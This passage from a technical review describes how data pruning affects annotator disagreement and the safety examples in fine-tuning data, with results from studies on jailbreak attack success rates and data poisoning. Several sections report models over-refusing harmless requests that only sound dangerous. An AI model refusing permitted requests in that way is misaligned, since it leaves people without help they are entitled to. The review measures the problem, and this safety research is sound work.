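For most groups, they found rules that pick out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Majority voting would label these conversations safe. An agreement filter would delete those with a close enough split, and if a majority vote followed, it would label the rest safe. Either way, the model would not learn that the group objected. The rules explained less of the disagreement for women, White raters and other groups that made up most of their category, which makes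 sense because those groups influence the overall vote most.

Groups also differed from each other. In one conversation, a user insists that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot responds kindly and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. These findings describe the majority in each group and leave out disagreement within it. The researchers checked the method's accuracy mainly on labels from language models, 71–83% of which it predicted correctly, so its rules for human groups are less certain.

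Some of the disagreement in DICES came from raters misunderstanding the task. They were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the instructions didn't settle. Clearer instructions would fix the first problem, but the second requires deciding what the chatbot should do. If an agreement filter deletes both kinds of item, developers have no reason to notice either problem.

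### A training experiment with five rules

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how the treatment of disagreement affects a trained model. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot responses to prompts about gender, with an average of 3.1 raters for each of 1,761 prompt–response pairs. The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in this score from the models before DPO. The number of labels in the last row is an estimate.

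| Treatment of the ratings | Toxicity labels left | Change in toxicity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's label | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about six times as much as keeping only unanimous items. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that consensus filtering suppresses minority perspectives.

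But the unanimous version had far less data. Ratings differed on 85.3% of the prompt–response pairs across the five qualities that participants judged, so a unanimity rule would keep only about 15% of items. A random sample of 260 items might have done just as badly, and the paper reports no such comparison. The items kept probably also differed from the rest in other ways. For example, two people are more likely to agree than five, so the rule keeps a larger share of the items with few raters.

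The three middle rows are a fairer comparison because each treatment left one label per item, so the amount of data can't explain the differences between them. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did, which may be due to random tie-breaking. With three raters and a five-point scale, all three can easily choose different ratings, and in those cases the researchers picked the majority label at random. Random tie-breaking would also explain why majority voting did hardly better than keeping one rater's label.

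Averaging the ratings reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating, even though averaging merges the minority's judgment with everyone else's. The experiment is therefore good evidence that developers lose something by discarding ratings, but it doesn't show that the minority's view must be kept separate for toxicity to fall. It also measured only average toxicity and didn't test whether the models served dissenting raters better.

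Another experiment by Ali and colleagues suggests that it matters which annotators remain after pruning. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic, by 0.035, than models trained on the same number of men's ratings. Yet women disagreed with each other as much as men did, with agreement on toxicity at 0.38 within both groups (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A filter that keeps a fair share of each demographic group can therefore still remove a minority within a group.

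### When a rating is not a stable preference

The strongest argument for filtering is that many ratings don't express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about or made one up on the spot. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 such conflicts they found in PRISM, the content gave no real basis for a preference, and that only one conflict reflected a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions can't be generalized to all ratings, because all 44 were cases in which people had contradicted themselves.

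They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One annotator gave a score of 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, an annotator's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

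To measure each annotator's consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance for a random set of the annotator's ratings}}$$

A value well below 1 means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly. Annotators below the median on this measure rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than those above it. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

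The 18.6% comes from simulated panels of five annotators and may combine two comparisons. Panels of consistent annotators reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent annotators reversed it on 11. If the 18.6% counts all 28 reversals, removing the inconsistent half of annotators reversed about 11% of verdicts. Either figure is large enough to matter for safety data. Because the consistent annotators were stricter, removing the inconsistent ones would probably preserve more warnings than it removed, unlike the 70% threshold on the lynching-tree conversation.

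Age, gender, ethnicity, politics and other traits barely predicted which annotators were inconsistent. This is some evidence that filtering for inconsistency wouldn't single out one demographic group, although the analysis covered only 97 annotators, too few to rule out small effects.

Because the measure treats high variance within a theme as inconsistency, the filter could remove annotators who make fine distinctions about high-stakes cases. Suppose a dataset contains one prompt that asks for methods of self-harm and another that asks how to help a friend who self-harms. A careful annotator might rate them 95 and 5 and look inconsistent, while someone who rates everything about self-harm at 90 looks perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

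Repeated items are a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents a rating, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. On the question about ageing parents, the 20 dissenters would pass this test, and someone who clicks at random would usually fail. But people who consistently misread the instructions, like the DICES raters who judged the user's words, would also pass.

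### Training on disagreement instead of removing it

Once developers have removed unreliable ratings, they can train a model on the disagreement that remains. With *soft labels*, the model learns from the proportions of ratings instead of only the most common one. The label for the lynching-tree conversation would be 59% unsafe, 34% safe and 8% unsure. A *per-annotator model* has a shared core and a separate output for each annotator, so it can learn that two people would rate the same item differently.

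*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compared both methods with ordinary majority labels on HateXplain. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Accuracy on contested posts | 57.9 | 57.7 | 54.5 |
| Accuracy on contested offensive posts | 45.4 | 46.2 | 24.5 |
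| Confidence when wrong about hateful/offensive splits | 71.0 | 64.8 | 49.5 |

Neither method improved accuracy on contested posts, but that result is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that developers must change how they collect labels. The accuracy figures appear to treat the majority's label as correct, so a model that gives the minority's answer is marked wrong. The per-annotator model also averaged the outputs for its 106 annotators, which is much like taking a vote. The paper acknowledges this second problem and its reliance on one dataset and one type of model. The fall in confidence may be more useful in practice, because a moderation system could send posts with uncertain labels to a person.

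Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, also models every annotator, but it lets the developer decide how much weight each group gets in the final answer instead of taking a plain average. For the lynching-tree conversation, 53% of a jury split equally between Black and White raters would be expected to answer "unsafe", compared with 36% of an all-White jury. Someone must still choose whose judgment counts, but the method makes that choice explicit. It also needs demographic information that HateXplain lacks, so the paper did not test it there.

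Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the rules found for underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that the combined model flags anything any group considers unsafe. This would protect warnings like the one about the lynching tree if the majority had voted the other way. The combined model can't represent a group that finds something acceptable when the majority doesn't, because the added rules can only make it rate a conversation as less safe. It would also include any rule that came from misreading the instructions.

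It can also help to ask annotators which responses are acceptable instead of which is best. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. For 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three people who judged them. Picking a single winner would discard the other acceptable responses. Chance alone would produce a similar figure, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would give the same result for about 80% of prompts. Still, unlike a forced choice, the ratings record every response a participant found acceptable.

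Zhang and colleagues had some success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. These models learned from every rating and estimated both how good a response is and how much annotators would differ about it. The best versions predicted annotators' preferences about as accurately as ordinary reward models trained on the same data, and they were better at recognising strongly contested pairs. On that test they scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, while the ordinary models scored less than 0.5. The improvement is modest, and many contested pairs would still go unrecognised.

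Developers can also use such a model to prune. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could remove contested pairs from training or handle them specially, and they recommend removing contested prompts from benchmarks judged by a language model. They found that 21 of the 50 most contested prompts in one benchmark, WildBench, involved a choice between refusing and complying, and the judge favoured complying in all 21. Removing those prompts stops the benchmark from penalising cautious models, but it also removes cases that test how a model handles requests some people consider dangerous.

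## What happens to safety examples in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning teaches a language model how to reply to people, including what to do when a request is dangerous. A *safety example* in fine-tuning data pairs a sensitive request with a reply that avoids harm. Developers need at least three kinds:

- *A harmful request with a refusal.* Someone asks for a guide to breaking into a house, and the reply declines.
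- *A crisis message with a careful reply.* Someone sends the farewell message about finding a home for the cat, and the reply asks about suicide and explains where to get help.
- *A harmless request that only sounds harmful, with an ordinary answer.* Someone asks how to kill weeds, and the reply explains how.

A question about killing weeds is low-stakes, but a model trained without such examples can learn to refuse any request that contains a word like "kill". All three kinds of examples tend to be rare in general instruction datasets, so a filter tuned for helpfulness can remove most of them without lowering the average quality of the data.

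### Why a score can rank a refusal low

Developers often have a language model rate each example, then keep the ones with the highest ratings. *AlpaGasus* (2023) used such ratings to cut Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, to 9,000. The resulting model did better on most tasks than one trained on the full set, and training took 14 minutes instead of 80. A refusal is likely to get a low rating for helpfulness because it doesn't give people what they asked for. Even if safety examples were kept at the same rate as the rest, a set of 500 would shrink to about 87.

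Scores that favour long replies also disadvantage refusals. Keeping only the longest replies can work well on ordinary benchmarks. In *T-SHIRT*, Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) trained a Llama model on the 5% of examples with the longest replies in an instruction dataset. Its average score was 46.8, compared with 42.2 when trained on the full dataset.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *DataRx* that the same rule, choosing the longest replies, did badly on safety data. They fine-tuned models on seven tasks, such as mathematics and coding, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. For Llama 3, the rate was 20.2% with no safety examples, 7.5% with a random selection from the Aegis safety dataset, and 53.7% with the longest replies from Aegis. Since adding the longest replies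 was worse than adding nothing, many of them probably complied with the harmful request instead of refusing it.

Even a formulaic refusal can be useful. In another DataRx experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced every reply in the safety data with the same one-sentence apology. Training on requests the model had previously answered harmfully lowered the attack success rate more than training on requests it already refused. Because the replies were identical, a score based on the reply alone could not have identified the more useful examples.

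Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is harder to predict. It compares the perplexity of a response *y* after the instruction *x* with its perplexity alone:

$$\text{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

Developers keep examples with high scores, which they consider more informative, but discard those with a score of 1 or more because the instruction doesn't help predict the response. They often compute the score with GPT-2, an old model that wasn't trained to refuse requests. A request for burglary tips might therefore hardly change the probability GPT-2 assigns to "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". If the refusal's perplexity is 10 alone and 9.5 after the request, its score is 0.95 and it ranks near the top, but if the perplexity rises to 10.5, the score is 1.05 and the developers discard it.

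Small differences in wording could decide whether pruning keeps or removes a safety example. Fu and colleagues found that replacing "average" with "mean" in one instruction lowered the IFD score sharply. They did not test refusals, so the effect on safety examples is an inference from the formula.

### Filters that delete refusals by their wording

Some developers delete refusals on purpose. For *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (2023), Lee, Cho and Yoo used ChatGPT to generate questions and answers on school and university subjects. They removed replies containing phrases such as "As an AI ...", which made up 1–2% of the samples and which they describe as containing illegal or unhelpful text. They also removed answers to questions that didn't match relevant Wikipedia passages.

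This was probably sensible for their dataset, since a refusal to explain photosynthesis teaches a model nothing useful. But the rule depends only on the wording of the reply, so it would also delete a refusal to explain how to poison someone. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) print two of their safety training examples in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. The reply about breaking into a house contains "as an AI language model", and the reply to a request for insults begins with the same phrase. A filter that ignores capitalization would delete both.

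A loss of 1–2% from a dataset of 107,000 examples, the size of Lee and colleagues' before filtering, would be roughly 1,100 to 2,100 examples. Bianchi and colleagues found that this many safety examples can make a model's replies substantially less harmful.

### How few examples make a difference

Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, then repeated the training after adding 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially.

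Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000. A developer could not tell from this score that a filter had deleted all 2,000.

The form of the safety examples mattered as well as their number. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", were more likely to comply with harmful instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house", than models trained on examples phrased as instructions. A filter that treats the two forms as duplicates could therefore remove the instruction examples and leave the model more likely to comply with harmful instructions.

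Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of smaller amounts of safety data in more detail in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They added examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and fine-tuned Llama 2 on the result. The table compares random selection with a method that picks only refusals of harmful requests and spreads them evenly across harm topics. The harm score runs from 0 to 4, and the attack success rate is in per cent.

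| Safety examples added | Random: harm score | Random: attack success | Refusals across topics: harm score | Refusals across topics: attack success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 2.16 | 50.7 | 2.07 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 38.7 | 1.59 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 27.4 | 1.19 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 14.4 | 0.80 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 8.7 | 0.61 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 7.1 | 0.53 | 6.3 |

With no safety examples, the harm score was 2.37. The damage from randomly removing safety examples depends heavily on how many are left. If a filter removed half of 1,000 examples, the attack success rate would rise only from 7.1% to 8.7%, but if it removed 900, the rate would rise to 38.7%.

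These comparisons assume that filtering keeps all 20,000 ordinary instructions. A filter that removed the same fraction of ordinary and safety examples would leave the share of safety examples unchanged, and Pham and colleagues did not test whether the share or the number of safety examples matters more.

Choosing the examples carefully helped most when there were 100 or 150 of them, and made little difference at 500 or more. Spreading the examples across topics and restricting them to refusals both seem to help. With 150 examples, the harm score was 1.48 for random selection, 1.32 for topic spread alone, and 1.19 for both together.

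### Losing harmless requests that sound harmful

Keeping only refusals causes a different problem by making the model too wary of harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". The model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave over-cautious replies to more than half of them. Its safety data had no examples showing when such a request is fine to answer.

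*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures what those examples add. The researchers built a set of 2,400 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless requests that sound harmful. Language models rewrote the harmless requests until a safety classifier wrongly flagged them. The researchers then took a Llama model with no previous safety training, fine-tuned it on the combined set, and compared it with models trained on 2,400 examples of only one kind.

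They report recall, which is 100% minus the average rate of unsafe replies, and precision, which is 100% minus the average rate of refusals on harmless requests. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training set (2,400 examples) | Recall | Precision | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests only | 97.9 | 43.5 | 2.1 | 56.5 |
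| Harmless-sounding-harmful requests only | 72.6 | 81.9 | 27.4 | 18.1 |
| Both | 95.6 | 72.3 | 4.4 | 27.7 |

Replacing half of the harmful requests with borderline harmless ones halved unnecessary refusals and roughly doubled the small rate of unsafe replies. If a pruning run deleted the borderline examples from a mixed set, a test using only harmful requests could show an improvement while the model became much less useful. Filters triggered by words like "kill" or "poison" are especially likely to cause this problem, as with the toxicity filters for pretraining text.

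The researchers chose harmless requests that models tend to refuse, so the refusal rate in this test doesn't measure how often models refuse in ordinary use. But refusing some requests of this kind could do serious harm. For example, if a child has swallowed painkillers, someone may ask how many are dangerous and need an answer quickly.

### Safety after general-purpose selection

Benchmarks for general instruction data often don't measure these effects. Fu and colleagues compared selection by language-model ratings, IFD and response length on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and general helpfulness. None of these benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. Training on the 5% of the data selected by their own method, a refinement of IFD, beat training on all of it by up to 5.5 points. If safety examples were kept at the same rate, 25 out of 500 would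 remain.

Gradient-influence methods such as LESS favour examples whose gradients resemble those of a chosen target task, so they would favour safety examples only if developers included safety in the target.

More direct evidence comes from *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026), which measured safety after several kinds of selection. They combined five datasets of safety preferences into a pool of 259,000 pairs, selected 30,000 with each method, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each selection. One method, DEITA, uses a general score for quality and complexity. Another, from Gao and colleagues, deletes the pairs with the highest validation loss. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, on three tests.

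| Selection | AutoDAN | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No preference training | 81.7 | 51.0 | 10.0 |
| Random | 6.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Quality and complexity (DEITA) | 24.4 | 21.0 | 4.0 |
| Deleting high-loss pairs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DOG-DPO | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

The general quality score was clearly worse than random selection here. For smaller models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, however, training on the data it selected gave an average resistance to attacks within about two points of random selection. The experiment shows that a general score can pick the less useful safety pairs. Because the pool contained only safety data, it doesn't show how often the score would discard safety pairs from a mixture with ordinary conversations.

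The model trained after deleting high-loss pairs refused 39% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, even though its results in the table look perfect. This is possibly because pairs that teach exceptions to a refusal rule have high losses, so the filter removes them first, but the researchers did not check this. The result shows why a test of harmful requests needs a matching test of harmless ones.

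### Selecting data for safety

Pruning can work well when developers design it for safety. In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang and colleagues embedded the preferred and rejected responses of each pair and subtracted one embedding from the other. The difference represents the direction in which the pair should move the model. They then used a determinant, as in the diversity methods described earlier, to select pairs with strong signals in different directions.

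On the 3-billion-parameter model, training on the selected 11.6% of pairs raised average resistance to attacks from 74.6% to 96.6%. Training on all pairs raised it to 97.7%, and training on a random selection of the same size raised it to 81.1%. The selected pairs gave about 95% of the full dataset's improvement, but the full dataset did better on tests of truthfulness and toxicity.

Diversity mattered more than signal strength. Ranking pairs only by strength raised the attack success rate on AutoDAN from 2.9% to 21.4%. But to limit noise, the method gives less weight to signals that are unusual for the dataset they come from, so it could also give less weight to a pair about a rare danger.

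Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, kept even less data. They worked with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They used a small classifier to estimate, from a model's internal activations, how likely the model was to refuse. In poorly aligned models, the estimate often stayed high during the reasoning and then dropped sharply just before the answer. Of 40,000 training examples, Yin and colleagues kept the 700 with the largest drops.

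Training on those 700 examples reduced the attack success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0%, close to the 2.5% reached with all 40,000. On WildJailbreak, the rate for a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 38.0% to 6.0%, compared with 1.0% for the full set. The smaller set gave most of the benefit in both tests, but on WildJailbreak it left six times as many successful attacks as the full set. The main comparison doesn't include a random sample of 700 examples, and Pham and colleagues' results suggest that even a few hundred random examples can help a great deal.

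Li and colleagues tried to cover as many kinds of risk as possible. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret, such as one for biological weapons. They treated a feature as safety-related if it appeared more often in safety data than in ordinary instructions, then repeatedly chose the request that added the most new features per word. The 1,200 harmful requests they chose covered 91.7% of the features that a language model labeled safety-related, compared with 70.8% for a random selection of the same size.

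When the method did not divide by the number of words, it preferred long requests, and the model gave unsafe replies to 5.8% of prompts in HarmEval, a test of harmful requests. With the division, the rate was 0.6%, compared with 1.7% for random selection. A bias towards length can therefore cause harm even in a method built for safety. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a small dataset may not cover certain extreme scenarios.

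Pruning matters more when the safety data is unreliable. In the *DataRx* experiments, adding random examples from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, raised Llama 3's attack success rate from 20.2% to 59.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples. To find refusals that would correct the model's current mistakes, their method compares the model's internal activations for each refusal in the dataset with those for the model's own reply to the same request, and keeps the examples with the largest gap. Selecting BeaverTails examples this way lowered the attack success rate to 13.7%. With Aegis, where random selection already worked well, the method lowered the rate only from 7.5% to 4.3%.

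One of the seven tasks was answering medical exam questions, and it shows how little task accuracy reveals about safety:

| Safety data added to medical training | Accuracy on medical questions | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 62.4% | 14.9% |
| Random from BeaverTails | 61.9% | 78.4% |
| DataRx selection from BeaverTails | 61.4% | 11.6% |

Accuracy varied by one point, while the attack success rate varied by 67 points. These figures concern harmful requests after medical training. None of the experiments in this section tested whether a model can still recognise a rare and dangerous disease, or a comparable case in driving, such as an unusual road hazard.

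DataRx and the version of Pham and colleagues' method in the table above also miss crisis conversations, because they consider only harmful requests paired with refusals. Someone in crisis who writes that they have found a home for their cat hasn't made a harmful request, and a good reply doesn't refuse. Both methods would therefore leave out this example, however useful it would be for training. Attack success rates wouldn't reveal the loss, because they measure only how a model responds to malicious requests.

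### Removing ordinary data that weakens refusals

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals by making it more compliant in general. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) reports that data kept by quality-based selection can still reduce safety. Developers can therefore also protect safety by pruning ordinary examples that weaken it.

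DataShield estimates how much each example would push the model towards complying, then removes the highest-scoring ones. The experiments used 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, another general instruction dataset, and removed 20% before fine-tuning Llama 3.1. The table shows attack success rates on DirectHarm4, a test of direct harmful requests.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---:|---:|
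| No fine-tuning | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| All 10,000 examples | 61.8% | 80.5% |
| 20% removed by DataShield | 32.5% | 47.0% |
| 20% removed by GradSafe, a rival filter | 58.3% | 78.8% |

Removing the same amount of data with GradSafe hardly helped, so the improvement came from which examples DataShield removed, not just from training on less data. The filtered models were still much less safe than the original model.

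This kind of filter could also delete the borderline harmless examples. If a model refuses to explain how to kill weeds, training it on an example that gives the explanation would make it more compliant. DataShield's score measures that change, so the example might rank among the riskiest. Zhang and colleagues judge the filter mainly by attack success, which would not reveal an increase in unnecessary refusals.

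## Ways to protect rare and minority examples during pruning

Developers usually have to change the selection rule to keep a dataset's rare, high-stakes and minority examples during pruning. They can set quotas for groups, exempt some examples from deletion, repair faulty examples, or give some examples more weight. Most of these changes need information that an ordinary pruning score lacks, such as which group an example belongs to or how much harm a mistake on it would do.

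### Quotas based on error rates

A quota fixes how many examples of each group survive. In DRoP, Vysogorets and colleagues set the quotas according to how badly a model does on each class. They justify this with a simple case in which a classifier sees one number per example and must choose between two classes. The numbers in class 0 follow a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. Those in class 1 have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier assigns everything above a threshold *t* to class 1, so the error rates of the two classes are

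$$R_0(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{-1 - t}{0.5}\right), \qquad R_1(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{t - 1}{1}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

If the classes are equally common, the average error is lowest where the two curves cross, at *t* = −0.17. The classifier then misclassifies 4.8% of class 0 and 12.1% of class 1. Class 1 has the higher error because it is more spread out, not because it is rarer.

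Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens when the threshold is the same number of standard deviations from both means:

$$\frac{t + 1}{0.5} = \frac{1 - t}{1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

Both error rates are then 9.1%, and the average error rises from 8.5% to 9.1%.

Ordinary training finds this threshold if the training set has the right class proportions. It puts the threshold where the two curves cross after each is scaled by its class's share of the data. At *t* = −⅓, the curve for class 0 is twice as high as the curve for class 1 because its spread is half as large. The scaled curves therefore cross there if the ratio of class 0 to class 1 examples equals the ratio of their spreads, which is one to two. With 1,000 examples of each class and room for 1,000 in total, developers would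 keep about 333 from class 0 and 667 from class 1.

Real classes don't have a single spread, so DRoP uses error rates instead:

1. Train a model briefly on the full dataset.
2. Measure its error rate *e*ₖ on each class *k*, using separate validation data.
3. Give each class the retention rate

$$d_k = d \cdot \frac{e_k}{\bar{e}}$$

where *d* is the retention rate for the whole dataset and *ē* is the average error rate, weighted by class size.

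4. If a class's rate comes out above 1, keep the whole class and share the leftover places among the other classes by the same rule.
5. Choose the examples within each class at random.

A class's retention ratio is therefore its error rate divided by the average error rate, unless the cap in step 4 applies. Suppose a model gets 60% of the 400 crisis conversations wrong and 20% of the other 199,600. The retention ratio for crisis conversations is about 3, so keeping 10% of the dataset keeps about 120 of them, compared with 40 under random pruning, and keeping 50% of the dataset keeps all 400.

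### Why random selection works better within a quota

The two-class calculation assumes that the examples kept from each class still resemble the whole class. Random selection makes this likely, but selection by a score often doesn't.

Suppose developers instead remove easy examples by deleting every example within 0.5 of its class's mean. This removes 68% of class 0 and 38% of class 1, leaving about 0.51 examples of class 0 for each one of class 1. That is almost exactly the recommended proportion, yet the best threshold stays at −0.17 because the examples near it determine its position, and all the deleted examples were far from it. Deleting 68% of class 0 and 38% of class 1 at random would also thin out class 0 near the threshold and move the best threshold to about −0.33.

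The same thing happened with images. When Vysogorets and colleagues cut CIFAR-100 in half using DRoP's quotas, selecting images at random within each class gave a worst-class accuracy of 45.3%, while selecting them by GraNd score gave 30.1%.

The table shows average accuracy, then worst-class accuracy (both in per cent), for DRoP with random selection.

| Dataset | Full data | 80% kept | 50% kept | 30% kept |
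|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8 / 84.8 | 91.8 / 84.9 | 89.5 / 85.9 | 86.5 / 82.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.0 / 35.8 | 68.0 / 40.3 | 63.7 / 45.3 | 57.2 / 34.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 61.6 / 17.8 | 58.1 / 16.9 | 51.3 / 20.0 | 45.8 / 16.2 |

On every dataset, the worst class did better with half the data than with all of it. Average accuracy fell by 6.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 10.3 on TinyImageNet, but plain random pruning lowered it by 5.2 and 8.0 points, so the quotas account for only one or two points of the drop.

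The classes in these datasets are equally large. DRoP also beat EL2N on average and worst-class accuracy when the researchers made TinyImageNet's largest class up to 20 times the size of its smallest. The crisis conversations are even more imbalanced, with ordinary conversations outnumbering them by about 500 to 1.

The evidence on text is less encouraging. Dharmasiri and colleagues used group labels to keep equal numbers of examples from each group, as far as group sizes allowed, and compared this with keeping a random 40% of the data. Balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy on seven of ten datasets, including Waterbirds, where it rose from 58.2% to 83.3%. But it lowered worst-group accuracy on both text datasets, from 77.4% to 72.0% on CivilComments and from 60.5% to 57.6% on MultiNLI. Neither study used text data to test quotas based on error rates.

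FairDeDup and coverage-centric selection, described earlier, also spread the surviving examples more evenly, but over listed concepts and levels of difficulty.

### Exempting isolated prompts

Developers can also forbid the deletion of certain examples. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, did this while looking for wrong labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each prompt, they used embeddings to list the 15 most similar prompts, which they call its incoming neighbours. They then counted its outgoing neighbours, the prompts that have it on their own lists. The *One-of-a-Kind score* is

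$$\text{OOK} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of outgoing neighbours}}{\text{number of incoming neighbours}}$$

A prompt that appears on no other prompt's neighbour list scores 1, and one that appears on 45 lists scores 1 − 45/15 = −2. Song and colleagues never deleted a prompt that scored above 0.9. With a divisor of 15, this rule protects prompts that appear on at most one other prompt's list.

They needed this rule because their test for errors relies on neighbours. They showed a language model a neighbouring pair with its label and measured how this changed the probability the model gave to the label they were testing. A wrong label often conflicts with its neighbours, but a correct label can too if the prompt's nearest neighbours are about something else. The researchers flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most extreme results. They then used Google's Gemini model to compare each pair with the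 neighbour that contradicted it most, and it classified 3,873 labels in all as wrong.

The exemption covered 2,409 prompts, or 1.5% of the dataset, and only 39 of them had labels that Gemini judged wrong. Among prompts on no other prompt's list, the rate of confirmed errors was 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the whole dataset. If developers had treated isolation as a sign of noise and deleted all 2,409 prompts, they would have lost about 60 prompts without a confirmed error for every prompt with one.

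Those rates count only errors in pairs that the test had flagged. When Gemini judged randomly chosen pairs the same way, it marked 14.9% of them as errors. The test may also miss more errors among isolated prompts, because their neighbours are less relevant. The result is a good reason not to delete prompts just because they are rare, but it doesn't show that their labels are as reliable as those of common prompts.

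The exemption protects single examples better than small groups. If three overdose messages are on each other's lists, each has at least two outgoing neighbours and a score of at most 0.87, so developers can delete all three. An overdose message surrounded by questions about leftover antibiotics could score even lower.

The score also ignores labels, so it doesn't protect minority preferences. On the question about ageing parents, most of a dissenting record's neighbours would carry the majority's label, which could make the minority's label look less likely and lead the test to flag it. The researchers told Gemini not to count matters of taste as errors, but they also tried deleting the flagged pairs directly, without using Gemini.

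Song and colleagues tested whether cleaning helped by training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on each of four versions of the dataset. The table shows how often each model favoured the response marked as preferred. The last column covers 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed.

| Training data | Change | All test pairs | Corrected test pairs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original | None | 68.45% | 69.01% |
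| Confirmed errors deleted | 3,830 deleted | 68.76% | 71.83% |
| Flagged pairs deleted | 8,344 deleted | 68.79% | 72.54% |
| Errors repaired | 2,890 labels reversed, 974 pairs deleted | 68.96% | 70.42% |

The overall gains are small, and a second run on the repaired data scored only 68.55%. The researchers also repeated the last fifth of training five times on both the original and the repaired data. Repair raised average accuracy on the corrected pairs from 68.3% to 71.9%, but accuracy on the whole corrected test set rose by only 0.15 points.

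All three cleaned versions included the exemption, so the experiment can't show what difference it made. The researchers also didn't measure accuracy on rare prompts separately.

### Repairing examples instead of deleting them

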